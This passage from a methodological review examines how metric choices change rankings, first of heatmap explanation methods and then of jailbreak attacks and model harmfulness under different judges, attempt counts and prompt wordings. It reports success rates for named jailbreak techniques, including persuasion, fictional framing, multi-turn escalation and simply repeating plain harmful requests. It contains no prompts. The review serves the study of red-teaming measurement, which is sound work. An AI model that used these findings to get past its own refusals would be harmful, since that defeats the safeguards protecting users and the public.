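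The paper proposes computing a separate replacement image for each classifier. An optimiser starts from the typical frequency content of natural images and adjusts how those frequencies are arranged until the activity entering the classifier's last layer is as close to zero as possible. The same replacement image is used for every photograph. On ResNet50, it removed information more efficiently than the standard replacement values while staying closer to the training data.

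This proposal is a better compromise by the two criteria that Picard and colleagues chose, but its replacement images are optimised almost directly for one of them. The optimiser is also not guaranteed to find the best image. Each classifier gets a different replacement image, so a difference between two classifiers' scores could come from those images. Researchers still need to test whether the proposal ranks heatmap methods correctly.

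### Disagreement between deletion, insertion and localization

The classifier's confidence can also distort both scores. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) applied nine heatmap methods to 12 image classifiers. Five were ordinary classifiers, five had the same designs but were trained on deliberately disturbed images to make them harder to fool, and two were trained on a mixture. The paper scored the heatmaps by deletion and insertion with grey replacement pixels, and by two localization metrics, the pointing game and the box-based localization score.

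Under deletion, the hardened classifiers had better heatmaps than the ordinary ones for every group of methods, but under insertion they had worse heatmaps. Across all the heatmaps, the Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.86. Because a low deletion score is good but a low insertion score is bad, this means that heatmaps that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

Differences in confidence explain most of this pattern. The hardened classifiers were much less confident than the ordinary ones. On correctly classified images, the hardened version of GoogLeNet had an average confidence of 0.49, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary version. If one classifier starts at 0.9 and another at 0.5, and the average probability along each curve is half the starting value, they score 0.45 and 0.25 on both metrics. The less confident classifier therefore scores better on deletion and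 worse on insertion, regardless of its heatmaps. Across classifiers, average confidence and average deletion score had a correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either metric to compare classifiers whose confidence differs.

This finding is a bigger problem for comparing classifiers than for comparing heatmap methods, because methods that explain the same classifier on the same images all start from the same confidence. Averaged over ten classifiers, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the best three of eight methods on all four metrics. The correlation of 0.86 reflects differences between images and classifiers as well as between methods, so it doesn't show that deletion and insertion rank the methods in opposite orders.

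The same caution applies to localization. Across individual heatmaps, the localization metrics' correlations with the deletion and insertion scores were close to zero (−0.10 to 0.18). But ranking methods by their average scores for ResNet-18 in Saliency-Bench gives a tau of 0.60 between the pointing game and insertion, and 0.20 between IoU and insertion. A low correlation would worry a doctor relying on one heatmap, but it is weak evidence about a ranking based on thousands.

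### Attempts to repair the scores

Researchers have known about these problems for years. *Sanity checks for saliency metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020) examined the metrics themselves, and Nourelahi and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that insertion and deletion scores are strongly correlated. The 2020 paper identified a problem, but the metrics still need a replacement value for missing pixels.

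Hooker and colleagues had already proposed a more radical solution in 2019, called ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"). They pointed out that accuracy may fall after deletion because information was lost or only because the altered image looks unlike the classifier's training images. ROAR deletes the pixels that the heatmaps rank as most important throughout the dataset, then retrains the classifier on the altered images. Because the new classifier has been trained on images with gaps, a fall in its accuracy is better evidence that the deleted pixels mattered.

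However, retraining produces a different classifier. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, object that such tests no longer evaluate the heatmap on the model it was meant to explain. For example, if a classifier relied on a dog's head, a new one trained on headless dogs may learn to use the legs, so that accuracy hardly falls even though the original heatmap was right about the head. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Nourelahi and colleagues left ROAR out because each of their more than one hundred combinations of method and classifier would have needed its own retraining.

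ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the original classifier but changes what replaces the deleted pixels. The outline of a deleted region can leak information, since a black hole in the shape of a dog still shows that the image contained a dog. ROAD fills the hole with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus some noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. This reduces one kind of error, but the choice of replacement values still affects the order of methods. Schinagl and colleagues report ROAD results for four methods on the same 5,000 images as their standard insertion and deletion test. They also used MAS, a variant that considers the size of the heatmap's values as well as their order. Each figure below is an insertion-type score minus a deletion-type score, so higher is better.

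| Method | Standard | ROAD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, not refined | 0.716 (1st) | 0.555 (1st) | 0.471 (2nd) |
| MDA | 0.624 (2nd) | 0.498 (3rd) | 0.497 (1st) |
| TIS | 0.565 (3rd) | 0.543 (2nd) | 0.230 (3rd) |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 (4th) | 0.463 (4th) | 0.174 (4th) |

ViT-CX ranks last on all three variants of the test, but the order of the other methods depends on the variant. Switching from the standard test to ROAD swaps the ranks of MDA and TIS, and switching to MAS puts MDA ahead of AHA.

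Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found that the ranking of six methods varied with the replacement value. To fix this, they suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a measure they call symmetric relevance gain. It gave more consistent rankings in their tests. Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and ten replacement values and found it as unstable as the separate scores. They suspect that the earlier tests did not include replacement values that remove a lot of information.

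The two-feature model shows that subtraction doesn't always stop the choice of replacement values from changing the winner. With zeros as replacement values, the difference is 0.13 for the order that starts with feature 1 and −0.13 for the other order. With (3, 0), the differences are −0.87 and 0.87, so the winner changes, as it did for deletion alone.

Nielsen and colleagues avoid replacing pixels. Their metric, EvalAttAI, nudges all the pixels slightly in proportion to the heatmap and rates the heatmap as more faithful if accuracy falls more steeply. The altered images look almost normal, but the metric tends to rank the plain gradient first, because for small nudges of equal overall size, the gradient is the direction that changes a classifier's output fastest. The plain gradient was the best method in their experiments. In the two-feature model, it always ranks feature 2 first, even though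 feature 1 contributes more to the score relative to a baseline of zero.

### Methods trained on the scores

By 2026, researchers were training heatmap methods directly on deletion and insertion scores. This is difficult because both scores depend on sorting the pixels, and a tiny change in a heatmap either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. Schinagl and colleagues replaced the sorting with a smooth approximation, in which a pixel can be partly deleted, and trained a network to produce heatmaps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Once trained, the network makes a heatmap in a single pass. Their method, AHA, also has a refined version that adds three training steps on the image being explained.

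Refined AHA had the best average on both scores for ViT-B/16. On ConvNeXt, a classifier of a different design, the best method depended on the score.

| Method on ConvNeXt | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 |
| AHA, not refined | 0.174 | 0.591 |
| AHA, refined | 0.158 | 0.608 |

AHA's training gave deletion and insertion equal weight, but Grad-CAM still scored best on insertion. Grad-CAM had come last on insertion for both vision transformers, so one could not have predicted its success here from a deletion result or from a result on another classifier.

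Training on a metric can also tie a method to particular settings. MDA searches for the best-scoring order separately for each image. Its developers' protocol uses black for deletion and a blur fitted to each image for insertion, on 5,000 photographs that the classifier labels with high confidence. Under that protocol, MDA scores 0.624 on insertion minus deletion and TIS scores 0.565. When Schinagl and colleagues averaged over three replacement values and used all 50,000 validation images, TIS scored higher, at 0.496 to MDA's 0.456. Both the images and the replacements changed, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal.

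In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a similar method, Ra-NEM, and compared it with eight others. Ra-NEM ranked first by insertion minus deletion on three of four classifiers. On VGG16, an older design, it ranked fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. They also tested whether the replacement value mattered, using Ra-NEM, RISE and Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt. The three methods ranked in the same order whether the replacement was noise, black or blur, though Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the test covered only three methods and Ra-NEM had trained on the same three kinds of replacement.

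A method trained on a metric might raise its score without becoming more faithful. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap network could learn to pick out scattered pixels that happen to disrupt the classifier's prediction. They try to prevent this by deleting whole regions during training, varying the size and position of the regions, and penalising isolated bright spots.

They also ran a test with a known answer. They added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and trained a new classifier. Its accuracy on sunglasses pictures with the circle rose to 100%, so it had almost certainly learned to use the circle as a shortcut. AHA's network had been trained on the original classifier, without the circle. Its heatmaps at first highlighted ordinary features of the pictures, but they shifted towards the circle as refinement optimised deletion and insertion on the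 new classifier. This is good evidence that optimising the two scores can help find the real cause of a decision, even when agreement with human marks would favour the wrong features. However, the evidence is a set of example images rather than a success rate, and a compact white circle is easier to find than most shortcuts.

### The same problem in language models

Heatmaps for language models mark the importance of words instead of pixels, and the equivalent of deleting pixels is blanking out words in the prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two scores that do this at random, using each word's importance, a number between 0 and 1, as its probability of being kept or removed. Soft-NS tends to keep the important words and measures how well the model's prediction is preserved, while Soft-NC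 tends to remove them and measures how much the prediction changes.

These scores are flawed because a method that gives high values to everything keeps more words. On film reviews, a control that assigned random importance kept 80 words on average, while the other existing methods kept between 8 and 21. The control beat all of them on Soft-NS. Huang and Chan fixed this by raising each method's values to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. They averaged the results over shares from 5% to 95%. They call the corrected scores π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, where π is the share.

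They also introduced a new heatmap method, Grad-ELLM, and tested it against eight others, including the random control, on Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). Its rank among the nine depends heavily on the metric.

| Metric | Place with Llama | Place with Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| π-Soft-NC | 1st | 1st |
| π-Soft-NC, attention frozen | 7th | 1st |
| π-Soft-NS | 7th | 7th |
| Deletion | 3rd | 3rd |
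| Insertion | 7th | 7th |

Deletion and insertion here count how often the model's answer flips, averaged over three classification datasets, while the other rows average over five. "Attention frozen" means the model can't shift its attention to other words after some are removed. With Llama, changing only this setting moves Grad-ELLM from first to seventh on the same metric.

Huang and Chan report these weaker results and say that the method isn't best under every metric. They attribute this to Grad-ELLM spreading importance over many words, so that small errors easily swap neighbouring words in the ranking. Insertion depends only on the ranking, whereas the π-Soft scores also use the importance values.

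Grad-ELLM's first places on π-Soft-NC are fragile. With Llama, one dataset of yes-or-no questions has scores several times larger than most of the others and dominates the average. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, plain attention and DeepLIFT. With Mistral, it leads DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of model layers Grad-ELLM uses, picking the number with the best π-Soft scores for each dataset and model. Most of the other methods ran with default settings, so some of Grad-ELLM's advantage on π-Soft-NC may come from tuning to that metric.

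## Jailbreak attacks ranked under different definitions of success

A jailbreak's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. Papers differ on what they count as success and on how many times the attacker may try, and either choice can reverse a ranking of attacks.

### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose a list has *n* requests and the attacker gets up to *K* attempts at each. Let *J*ᵢₜ be the judge's label for the response to request *i* on attempt *t*, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The most common version of the rate is

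$$\text{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\le K} J_{it}$$

The maximum for a request is 1 if any attempt succeeded, so the result is the share of requests with at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks instead. A request with one success in 100 attempts counts as much as a request with 100.

Before calculating this rate, a researcher has to decide what success means. It could mean that the model did not refuse, that it broke its developer's policy, or that it gave the attacker useful help. The researcher also has to choose a judge, set *K*, and decide how to combine the attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists several ways of combining them that are all called attack success rate. Some papers average over all attempts, some count a request as a success if any of several versions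 of the attack worked on it, and some report only the version that did best over the whole list of requests.

Suppose attacks A and B each have four wordings, and a researcher tries every wording once on each of four requests. All of A's wordings work on the same two requests. Each of B's wordings works on only one request, a different one for each wording.

| How the attempts are combined | Attack A | Attack B |
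|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 50% | 25% |
| Best single wording | 50% | 25% |
| Any of the four wordings | 50% | 100% |

Attack A is better for someone who can try only once, while attack B is better for someone who can try all four wordings. Reporting an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% for one and 100% for the other doesn't show which is stronger.

### Eight attacks under three judges

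*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tests eight attacks on three small open-weight models: Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B, both from 2023, and the newer Qwen3-8B. It uses 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and scores the responses in three ways.

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second procedure uses a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and counts a risk score above 0.5 as a success. The third uses a larger model, Qwen3-30B, with the written instructions from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, to check whether the response refuses and to rate how specific and convincing it is.

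The percentages below pool the three models, so each is out of 150 cases.

| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0 (1st) | 62.7 (1st) | 2.7 (8th) |
| Refinement by another model (PAIR) | 91.3 (2nd) | 46.0 (2nd) | 20.7 (6th) |
| Rewriting | 88.0 (3rd) | 15.3 (4th) | 22.7 (5th) |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0 (joint 4th) | 0.0 (8th) | 37.3 (2nd) |
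| Gradient search (GCG) | 66.0 (joint 4th) | 21.3 (3rd) | 26.7 (4th) |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3 (6th) | 6.7 (joint 5th) | 36.7 (3rd) |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0 (7th) | 6.7 (joint 5th) | 52.7 (1st) |
| Examples in the prompt | 14.0 (8th) | 1.3 (7th) | 15.3 (7th) |

Translation into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training models, drops from first to last in the ranking. To see why, the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses, one for each request, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. One request was for a letter to someone's employer containing false accusations, and Vicuna returned a garbled restatement of it. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

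Tau-b between the keyword ranking and the StrongREJECT-style ranking is −0.47. It is still −0.29 without translation, because PAIR and rewriting also fall from near the top of the keyword ranking. The classifier's ranking mostly agrees with the keyword ranking (0.67) and is negatively correlated with the StrongREJECT-style ranking (−0.47).

Keyword matching is sometimes stricter than the StrongREJECT-style judge. With persuasion on Vicuna, keyword matching counted 46 of the 50 requests as successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge counted all 50. This can happen because a response may include an apology or a warning and still give the attacker what they asked for. The classifier and the StrongREJECT-style judge also disagreed on DeepInception, where the classifier found no successes and the StrongREJECT-style judge found 56.

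Persuasion's first place under the third judge is much less secure than translation's last place. DeepInception beat persuasion on both Llama 2 (30% to 22%) and Qwen3 (50% to 36%), and persuasion leads overall only because of its perfect result on Vicuna. Persuasion also got five responses per request, with the judge using the best one, while DeepInception got one. Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the results, and it gave all 50 outcomes on Vicuna the maximum score of 1. Its judgments need checking against human labels, which the study did not have.

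Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits. They used only 50 requests and three small models, ran the full experiment once, and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Some details of which responses each judge received are unclear. The order in the middle of the table therefore means little, and DeepInception leads AutoDAN by only one success under the third judge. But the gap of 93 percentage points for translation is far too large to be chance, and the responses show where most of it came from.

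### What StrongREJECT scoring excludes

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed StrongREJECT partly because translated requests could produce empty responses. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic and sending them to GPT-4, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses. They concluded that existing judges gave too much credit for not refusing, so StrongREJECT's score also depends on how useful the response is.

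Let *r* be 1 if the response refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and let *s* and *c* be ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. Rescaling each rating to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them gives

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\times\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, as does a compliant response with the lowest rating on both scales. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625.

The original benchmark averages these scores. Nguyen and colleagues instead count a response as a success when its score exceeds 0.5, and this threshold can also change a ranking. If every response to attack A scores 0.5, while 40% of the responses to attack B score 1 and the rest score 0, A has the higher average (0.5 versus 0.4) but the lower success rate (0% versus 40%). Using a threshold made little difference in their experiment because Qwen3-30B gave nearly every response a score close to 0 or 1.

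Souly and colleagues tested whether their score ranks attacks as people do. Five paid labellers rated how far each of 1,361 responses, produced with 17 attacks, had been "jailbroken", and the researchers used the median rating as ground truth. They then compared the ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo based on human ratings with the ranking from each automated judge.

| Judge | Spearman's rho with the human order |
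|---|---|
| Keyword matching | −0.39 |
| Language model asked only whether the response refuses | −0.29 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, written rubric | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | 0.90 |

Keyword matching did worse than random ordering would on average. The negative correlation suggests that the attacks best at preventing refusals tend to produce worse answers.

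Two further experiments support that explanation. In one, the researchers applied 37 attacks to requests for Dolphin, a model trained to have no safety restrictions. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so any fall in quality had to come from the attack making the model less able to answer. In the other, they applied the attacks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both, the attacks that prevented the most refusals in ordinary models also tended to lower the quality of the answers. Disguising a request can get it past a model's safety training, but it can also make the request harder for the model to understand.

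This evidence comes from the score's own developers, but a later comparison also favours StrongREJECT. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. StrongREJECT's rubric ranked second on both, agreeing with the human labels on 89.5% of responses in one set and 93.0% in the other. JADES, a newer judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, reached 92.3% and 95.2%. JADES's developers also built the first dataset, which may have helped it there, but it ranked first on the second dataset too.

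The same comparison shows why a plausible overall success rate is weak evidence that a judge works. People labelled 73 of the 330 responses in the second dataset (22%) as successes. On these responses, the judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision (the share of responses it called successes that really were) of 64.7%. Mu's published figures imply that it called about 85 responses (26%) successes. This is close to the 22% that people found, but about 30 of the judge's successes were false and it missed about 18 real ones. If most of the false successes came from one attack, that attack would rise in the ranking while the overall rate still looked plausible.

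StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing a response is, so fluent instructions that would never work can still score well. Usefulness is also the wrong test for some harms, such as threatening messages and hate speech, where the text itself is harmful whether or not it is informative. A developer who only wants the model to decline certain topics might reasonably count any non-refusal as a failure. Even then, a list of refusal phrases is a poor way to detect refusals, since a model can decline in words that aren't on the list.

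### How extra attempts raise the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues say a comparison of success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Even if both figures were accurate, the comparison would be worthless, because patients on the old treatment had an extra year in which to die. Comparing an attack that gets many attempts with one that gets a single attempt is incoherent in the same way.

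The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate for a single request. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. The attack is the same in all three cases, and only the number of attempts differs.

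The formula applies to one request at a time, and using it on an average can be badly misleading. Suppose one request in ten has a success probability of 0.1 and the others can never succeed. The average over all requests is again 1%, but after 90 attempts the success rate is only 10%, because no amount of repetition helps with the other nine. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats *p* as unknown and gives it a beta distribution, with parameters α and β. Under that model, the expected success rate after *N* attempts is

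$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the rate after 90 attempts is about 21%. Two attacks with the same rate for one attempt can therefore differ widely at 90, and an attack that leads at one attempt can trail later.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each was allowed. Under the StrongREJECT-style judge, rewriting had scored 64% and DeepInception 32%, but rewriting had run five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had received one response per request. When the researchers cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%.

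The number of responses may not explain all of this. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, and a single search can get stuck because each round builds on the one before. If DeepInception had had the same 32% chance of success on every request, five independent attempts would have succeeded on about 85% of requests. The observed 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

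Some published comparisons have given attacks different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for GCG. The new attack sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, or 392 responses per request, and a separate scoring model selected the best. GCG got one response per request. If each attempt had even a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Both numbers may be right, but they don't show that the new attack is more effective. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, which was feasible because its search had produced 500 candidate prompts for each request.

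In a repeat of the experiment with 49 samples per setting, the success rate for one attempt stayed at around 20% for most settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose as the settings made the model's word choices more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed on each attempt, but it moved many others from almost no chance of success to a small one. The rate for one attempt is 20% whether one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, or every request succeeds a fifth of the time. Over 49 attempts, the rate for at least one success is still 20% in the first case, but nearly 100% in the second.

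This suggests a simple baseline of sending the plain request repeatedly without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B Chat and 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 attacks. With 50 samples per request at a very random setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks had a published rate of 88% on that model, with roughly as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were different, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Many of the 160 requests were also not very harmful. Of ten meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, the researchers considered only one a clear violation, and Llama 2 had answered 31% of the whole list on the first plain attempt. Some of the successes in the 83% were probably requests that the model was free to answer.

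Luo and Han provide better evidence on how strong this baseline is, because they sent plain requests with several limits on the number of attempts and scored all the responses with the HarmBench classifier. The figures are the percentage of 100 requests that succeeded at least once.

| Attempts per plain request | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 4 | 46 | 7 |
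| 15 | 83 | 7 | 56 | 7 |
| 36 | 94 | 9 | 63 | 8 |
| 80 | 98 | 9 | 67 | 11 |

On Vicuna, 80 plain attempts beat all four attacks that use a language model to write prompts, even though each attack also got 80 attempts. The best of these attacks, ReNeLLM, scored 91%. A paper that tested them only on Vicuna, without the plain baseline, could have presented all four as successes even though they did worse than simple repetition. On GPT-4o, however, repetition scored only 11%, while ReNeLLM scored 87%. Repetition works when a model's refusals are unreliable, but does little when the chance of success on most requests is close to zero.

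Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 each plain request 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once under keyword matching, 80% did under the trained classifier, and 50% did under the StrongREJECT-style judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. With a single plain attempt, no request had succeeded under any judge. The best of the eight attacks had reached only 30% on this model under the StrongREJECT-style judge, but that figure isn't comparable with the 50% because it came from one response per request.

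Repeating plain requests to Llama 2 had success rates of 9% in one study, 50% in another and 83% in a third. The highest rate came from the fewest attempts. The studies used different requests, judges and degrees of randomness, so none of these rates is a fixed property of the model.

### How judge errors change the order

Two attacks can have the same definition of success, the same requests and the same number of attempts, and still end up in the wrong order because of the judge. Let α now be the true success rate for single attempts. The judge correctly labels some share of the real successes, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly labels some share of the failures as successes, the false positive rate (FPR). Real successes make up α of the responses and failures make up 1 − α, so the expected rate is

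$$E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for every attack and model, and TPR is higher than FPR, errors can shrink the gaps between success rates but cannot reverse their expected order. The order can reverse when the judge's error rates differ between attacks or models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that have the same true success rate and on which the judge is equally accurate. The following error rates produce their result.

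| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B appears 14 points less safe than system A, and a larger test would only make researchers more confident in this false difference. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on both systems would not reveal the problem. If B's true rate were 0.40, its expected ASR would be 0.54, so B would look eight points less safe than A despite being ten points safer.

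The same arithmetic applies to two attacks on one model. A judge's errors are likely to vary between them, because an attack that disguises requests in code produces different-looking responses from one that asks for a story. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and target model. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a persuasion attack scored zero on every model under keyword matching but up to 0.43 on GPT models under another judge.

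These errors can be much larger than the differences between attacks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that a dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, with a precision of 83.5%. Three general language models used as judges had similar or better precision (81% to 94%) but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. The success rate measured by a judge equals the true rate times the share of harmful responses it catches, divided by its precision. If half of the responses were harmful, the measured success rate would be about 58% with the classifier and 3% or 4% with the language model that caught the fewest.

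When TPR and FPR are known, researchers can undo the damage by rearranging the formula:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, as it should. But the calculation requires people to label a sample of responses for each attack and each model, because error rates measured on one attack may not hold for another. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance for each attack and model, and note that jailbreak papers rarely do.

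False positives matter much more when an attack gets multiple attempts. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, then an attack that never works has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, chance of being counted as successful at least once in 50 attempts. A judge that seems excellent on single responses may therefore be useless for scoring the best of 50, and researchers need to test it on the responses that the selection process picks.

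### When a best-of-many rate is fair

One objection is that real attackers get many attempts. Someone seeking dangerous instructions will not give up after one refusal, and needs only one good answer. On this view, the success rate for a single attempt understates the danger, and a best-of-392 rate is closer to what a developer should worry about.

This objection is partly right. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call the attacker's best case one valid threat model among others, and Nguyen and colleagues argue from their repeated requests that a single refusal is poor evidence of safety. A best-of-*K* ranking is therefore legitimate if *K* is the same for everything in it. The objection doesn't justify giving many attempts to the new attack but not its rivals, or leaving out the plain request with the same number of attempts.

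Many attacks succeed more often than plain requests given the same number of attempts. With 80 attempts each, ReNeLLM averaged 76% across the six models Luo and Han compared, against 37% for plain requests. But with five attempts each, attacks that ask the model to play a character scored only zero or one out of 100 on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while plain requests scored seven and five. Luo and Han matched attempts only within each type of attack, with limits from five to 80, so their results don't support a single ranking of all 19 attacks. They also report that the strongest commercial models kept attacks near zero in pilot runs, so these rates don't show how well the attacks work on those models.

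Attacks that spread a request over a conversation provide the best test of how much the number of attempts and the choice of judge each matter. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these attacks on 159 requests. It first used the settings from the original papers, with up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then limited every attack to ten exchanges and the same number of retries. It scored the results with each attack's own judge, and again by requiring three judges to agree. These are the success rates on GPT-4o, in percent.

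| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 exchanges | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

Crescendo rises from fourth in the first column to first in the last, while Chain of Attack falls from first to third. Kendall's tau between those two columns is zero. Changing only the limits on attempts gives a tau-b of 0.53 with the original order, and changing only the judging gives 0.20, so the judging seems to matter more. This comparison is rough because it covers only five attacks and one target model. On GPT-5, XTeaming beats Crescendo under the strictest conditions, by 25.2% to 18.3%.

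Foot-in-the-Door's fall from 86.8% to 17.6% may also exaggerate its weakness. These attacks use their judge's verdicts to decide whether to continue. An attack with a lenient judge can stop at a response that the other two judges reject, even if continuing might have produced a better one. Researchers would have to rerun all five attacks with the same judge to guide them to tell whether the attack itself is weak or just stops too early.

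Matching the number of responses doesn't equalise the resources that attacks need either. Gradient search needs access to a model's internals and heavy computation before it sends a prompt, and other attacks call a second language model for every prompt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of attempts and reporting computation separately. If one attack's curve is above another's throughout, the choice of *K* doesn't affect their ranking. If the curves cross, researchers can report where, and a developer can use the part of the plot that matches the attackers it expects.

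Even a fair ranking of individual attacks may not measure what matters to a defender, because an attacker can try more than one. Maple and colleagues found that the best single version of an attack fails on some requests where other versions of it succeed. The same is true across different attacks. When Souly and colleagues ran 37 of them on GPT-4o, the best one had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74, but choosing the most effective attack for each request raised the average to 0.95. A developer who blocked only the top-ranked attack would leave the model open to most of the attacks that account for this difference.

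## Models ranked for harmfulness under different judges and prompt sets

The judges that score jailbreaks also rank models. A harm benchmark sends each model a list of harmful requests, often with no jailbreak attached, and ranks the model with the lowest share of harmful responses as the safest. Using a different judge or list of requests can change the ranking.

### One judge and 12 wordings

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang kept the judge model the same and changed only its instructions. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined a harmful response as one giving specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. They differed in whether they told the judge to split the response into claims and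 check each one or to give a single overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge a persona, such as a senior safety evaluator, or just stated the task. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, meant to differ only in phrasing.

In Zhang's published rates for six models, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. The difference was 18.6 points for GLM-5 and 17.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

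| Instruction to the judge | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, with persona | 6.6% | 5.7% | 15.8% |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 10.2% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| Overall verdict, with persona | 12.9% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Overall verdict, no persona | 14.5% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Asking for an overall verdict raises the average rate by 2.9 points, and dropping the persona raises it by 1.5. Zhang had expected these two changes to matter, but the rewording between versions 2 and 3 has a larger effect, raising the rate by 8.6 points, from 8.4% to 17.0%.

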